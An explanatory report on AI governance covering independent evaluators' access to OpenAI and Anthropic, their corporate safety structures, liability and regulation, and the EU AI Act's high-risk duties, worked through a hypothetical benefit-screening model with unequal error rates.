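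OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In its first results from this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also said that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to block this criticism, but it did redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that the details could speed up other developers.

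That argument is plausible, because a description of what makes research faster is useful to a competitor. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the basis for it. A second evaluator with access to the full report could check whether the unpublished evidence supports the conclusion and publish its finding without revealing details. The current arrangement is still much better than the one for Eticas's child-welfare audit, where the clients withheld the entire report.

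These evaluators have no legal power, unlike bank examiners. They work inside the companies under an agreement, and a company that disliked their findings could decline to renew the agreement. Their subject is also narrow. An estimate of how fast models improve, for example, does not show whether Claude refuses more harmless questions in Korean than in English.

### Protection for the public or power for insiders

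The argument for these structures is that they let directors put safety first. The trust's appointees will not lose their seats if Anthropic's share price falls, and OpenAI's directors have a legal reason to reject an investor's objection to a delay. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". A body that can replace directors may also influence managers without ever using that power, although such influence is nearly impossible to observe.

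Critics answer that control has moved from investors to insiders. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. At Anthropic, the founders control most stockholder votes, and two of them sit on the board. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, according to KSL. The company has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is one of the two founders on the board.

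The choice of trustees matters too. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four trustees in October was known mainly for work on AI safety. Frazier called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The critics have the stronger argument on accountability, since affected people have no say in choosing trustees or foundation directors and cannot remove them. Investors would not necessarily protect them better, because a conventional board would answer to stockholders, who mostly want a return. OpenAI's structure has stronger rules, because directors must leave profit out of safety decisions and an attorney general can go to court, while Anthropic's has more disinterested overseers, because its trustees gain nothing when the company's value rises.

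### Regulation and liability instead

Liability would give even a purely commercial company a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a delay costs OpenAI $500 million. If releasing the model on time added a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs the public $100 billion, the expected harm would be $1 billion, twice what the company would gain. A profit-seeking board would wait if courts made the company pay for the full loss. But if victims could prove only a fifth of their losses, the expected bill would be $200 million and the board would go ahead. An accident could also cost more than the company is worth, and then the company could not pay in full.

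Lawsuits work best for a person with a serious, provable injury and do little for millions of people who each receive slightly worse answers. A regulator could set a minimum standard for everyone and demand test results before anyone gets hurt. It could also cover developers that have neither a trust nor a foundation, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises bind only those two companies. The European Union takes this approach, placing legal duties on providers whatever their corporate form.

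Gadinis gives the main argument for company rules: developers understand their technology better than regulators, who lag far behind. Anthropic published the first policy linking safety tests to a model's capabilities in 2023, and two rivals adopted similar ones within months. This argument supports letting companies write the first draft of the rules, but it doesn't justify letting them judge their own compliance. A legislature could extend OpenAI's condition to every large developer by barring directors from weighing profit in safety decisions, and let a regulator enforce it. The legislature would first have to define "safety decision", a term the California memorandum does not define.

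## The European Union's rules for high-risk systems

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act depend on what a system is for. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict duties. Providers of some other systems, including most chatbots, mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the Act imposes few duties on the rest. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in a separate chapter.

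### Which public uses are high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, has eight areas. These entries matter most for public services:

- judging who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
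- classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, and ranking emergency patients by urgency
- filtering job applications and evaluating candidates
- identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database.

The rest of the list includes education, border control, the courts and several other police uses. Driverless taxis remain mostly under vehicle safety law.

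An agency's software can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. *Essential Services*, a set of examples from the European Commission, counts software that flags benefit claims for a human investigator as high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged claims in this way. The high-risk examples don't include software that only decides which office should handle a claim, or software that checks private health insurance claims. They do include a tool that selects healthcare applications for closer examination. A European version of the Medicare pilot might therefore be high-risk in a public programme but not in a private one.

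Providers can claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as translating an application. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, according to *High risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### What providers and public bodies must do

The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, who uses it. A city that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

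Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The Act also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

Europe restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, but Article 4a, which lawmakers added in 2026, lets providers and deployers use it when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing makes outside audits harder, but an agency could calculate the error counts for each group itself and give an auditor only the totals.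 This approach worked well in simulations by Zaccour and colleagues.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign trained staff to oversee the system. When a system identifies someone at a distance, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities.

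Article 49 requires providers to register their systems in an EU database and public bodies to register their own use of them. Most of the database is public, but entries on policing and migration are not.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and companies that provide public services, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe whom the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the results to a national authority. *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, adds that deployers must keep the assessment up to date and tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them.

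Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

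### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the central ones.

| Rule | Articles | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 5 | 2 February 2025 (bans on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material: 2 December 2026) |
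| Permission to use sensitive data to find bias | 4a | 27 July 2026 |
| Registration, incident reports, explanations | 49, 73, 86 | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Bias checks, human oversight, rights assessments for listed uses | 10, 14, 26, 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | | 2 August 2028 |

The duties in the third row have little practical effect yet. They concern only high-risk systems, and the article that defines a high-risk system does not apply to listed uses until December 2027. A claimant who demanded an explanation under the Act today would probably fail.

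Older systems have longer to comply. If a public authority starts using a system before 2 December 2027, it and the provider have until 2 August 2030, unless someone significantly changes the design. The provider can keep selling the same design after December 2027 if it sold at least one copy before then. The Act sets no final deadline for systems meant for private use, so a private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely without meeting the high-risk rules.

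### Why the Act sets no number for fairness

The Act does not set a permitted gap between groups or specify which measure to use, such as false positive rates or false discovery rates. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, but lets them choose suitable ones. Separate EU laws forbid indirect discrimination, but courts apply them case by case, without a fixed ratio.

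Technical standards could fill some of the gap. Authorities presume that a provider following an official "harmonised" standard meets the part of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had been published. It covers quality management, which is how a company organises and records its work. A company could therefore follow it and still sell a model whose results differ widely between groups.

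A later standard could specify how to measure bias and how large a test should be. A single maximum gap would be harder to defend because a threshold that suits one place can fail a fair system in another, as Jafta and colleagues showed with simulated cities. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Duball (2026) describes in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, don't set a maximum gap either. They help organisations decide whether a system is high-risk, but not whether it is fair enough.

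### Who checks the provider

In most cases, the company that wants to sell a system also judges whether it complies. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to carry out an internal check, with no outside body, for every area on the high-risk list except biometrics. Lawmakers thought that few certifiers yet had the experience to judge such systems. The provider also chooses the fairness measure, so it can pick one that its product passes.

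Biometric providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine the system. The delay in writing standards makes these outside checks more likely, but they could become optional once the standards exist. A provider can normally choose its notified body, which creates another conflict of interest, since an assessor with a strict reputation may lose customers. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority assesses it instead. Britain's planned law on police facial recognition would require independent testing, with no option to self-assess.

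After a system is in use, national market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation, test it and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. For many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider instead. Equality bodies can also get the documentation, but under the 2026 amendments they must request it through the market surveillance authority. An authority uses its powers only on the cases it chooses to examine. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of the high-risk list without a new law, but has not done so.

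### One screening system, from test to complaint

A hypothetical city buys a new model in January 2028 to flag benefit claims for investigation. The city receives 10,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them from migrants, and 10 per cent of the claims from migrants and from everyone else contain an error. The model catches 60 per cent of the claims with errors in both groups, but wrongly flags 12 per cent of migrants' correct claims and 6 per cent of everyone else's. Each year, it wrongly flags 216 claims from migrants and 432 from other people.

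The provider trained the model on records of past investigations. Checking these records under Article 10 should reveal that they contain few migrants, or only people whom staff already suspected. It may not reveal that investigators looked harder at migrants, because the records show only what the investigators wrote down. Article 4a allows the provider to use data on ethnicity to test the model. The provider then decides that the share of claims flagged may differ between groups by up to 10 percentage points. The model flags 16.8 per cent of migrants' claims and 11.4 per cent of other claims, so it passes, even though a migrant with a correct claim is twice as likely to be investigated as anyone else with a correct claim.

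The provider checks its own documents, declares that the system complies and registers it. This self-check would catch a missing test report or an undocumented change, but probably not a poor choice of fairness measure. Registration at least lets journalists and claimants' groups find out that the system exists.

Before using the model, the city must assess whom it could harm. Officials who do this properly will ask for error rates by group and notice the difference between 6 and 12 per cent. Others may write only that staff will review every flag. The Act encourages cities to consult the people affected but doesn't require them to do so or to follow the advice they get.

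In daily use, trained reviewers will clear many of the 648 people the model wrongly flags each year. They see one case at a time, so none of them will notice the disparity unless the city counts results by group. They also won't see the 400 faulty claims the model missed.

A single mistaken flag is unlikely to count as a serious incident that must be reported. The pattern of mistaken flags might count if it amounts to illegal discrimination, but the reporting deadline matters only after somebody finds the pattern and connects it to the model. A claimant who fell seriously ill because the city stopped her payments would be a clearer case.

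Suppose the city suspends a migrant's benefit for six weeks and then finds that her claim was correct. When she asks why, she learns that the model flagged her because she had moved twice and had a gap in her work history. This explanation could help her correct a wrong address, but it would not tell her that the city investigates migrants with correct claims twice as often as other people. It would give her little basis for challenging the decision, although *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to do so.

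If the city had investigated her without suspending the payment, it could have argued that it had made no decision that required an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also expects the right to have limited effect, because data protection law already contains a similar one.

A claimant can complain to the market surveillance authority. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can do this, so a claimants' group could complain for her and include other cases. The authority could then obtain the test results by group and find the disparity. It could order changes to the model, but the Act gives her no right to compensation, which she would have to seek in court under other laws, such as those on equality or data protection. The Act also leaves each country to decide how far it can fine its own public bodies.

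### Too costly or too late

Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they delay the duties and leave most of them unchanged. Compliance costs are harder to bear for a city that builds its own system than for a supplier with many customers. If compliance cost €300,000, a supplier to 30 cities could recover it by charging each €10,000, but a city with its own model would pay the full amount, which is more than half of what Amsterdam spent on the whole of Smart Check. Small companies may use simplified paperwork, but this does not help a city that builds its own system.

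Lawmakers gave a narrower reason for the delay, which was that without standards or national authorities, companies would have had to guess what compliance required and perhaps do the work twice. This is a fair reason to delay technical tests but a weak one to postpone the assessment of fundamental rights, since a city doesn't need a European standard to describe whom its model could harm or to tell claimants that it uses the model.

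Consumer groups criticised the amendments for weakening protection, while industry groups wanted deeper cuts, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. For some people the delay is much longer than the official 16 months. Under the original dates, a screening model that a city introduced in September 2026 would have had to comply at once, but it now has until August 2030, almost four years later. Claimants still have rights under equality and data protection law, but such laws were in force during the Dutch childcare scandal and did not prevent it.

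The two complaints are partly compatible. Much of the cost comes from documentation, while a few tests by group provide much of the protection, so a cheaper law could have required those tests earlier. Lawmakers instead kept nearly all the duties and postponed them, including the tests.

### What a contract can add

A city can set its own conditions without waiting for 2027 or 2030, by writing them into the contract when it buys a system. These conditions can be more specific than the Act. In the imagined case, the city could refuse any model whose false positive rate for one group is more than 1.25 times the rate for another, and the model would fail because its ratio is 2.0.

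To enforce this, the city would have to check a random sample of claims, whether or not the model had flagged them. With about 400 claims from each group, it would detect a gap between rates of 6 and 12 per cent roughly four times in five. Detecting a smaller gap would require a much larger sample. Most of the sampled claims would be correct, so staff should check them from the files and keep paying the claimants.

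The contract could also require a pilot and an independent tester whom the supplier neither chooses nor pays. As Eticas proposes, it could require the results to be published whatever they are. Barcelona could have required TalentClue to log every search and filter. Even if a supplier refuses to reveal how its model works, a city can insist on test access and withhold part of the price until the model passes the tests.

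The weakness of contracts is that the city decides whether to enforce them. An official who championed the system may prefer not to, and a claimant who is not a party to the contract usually can't. Small towns also have little bargaining power with a large supplier, though several could buy together and share the cost of the tests. A city that builds its own model has no supplier to contract with, so its council would have to impose the same conditions on its own staff.
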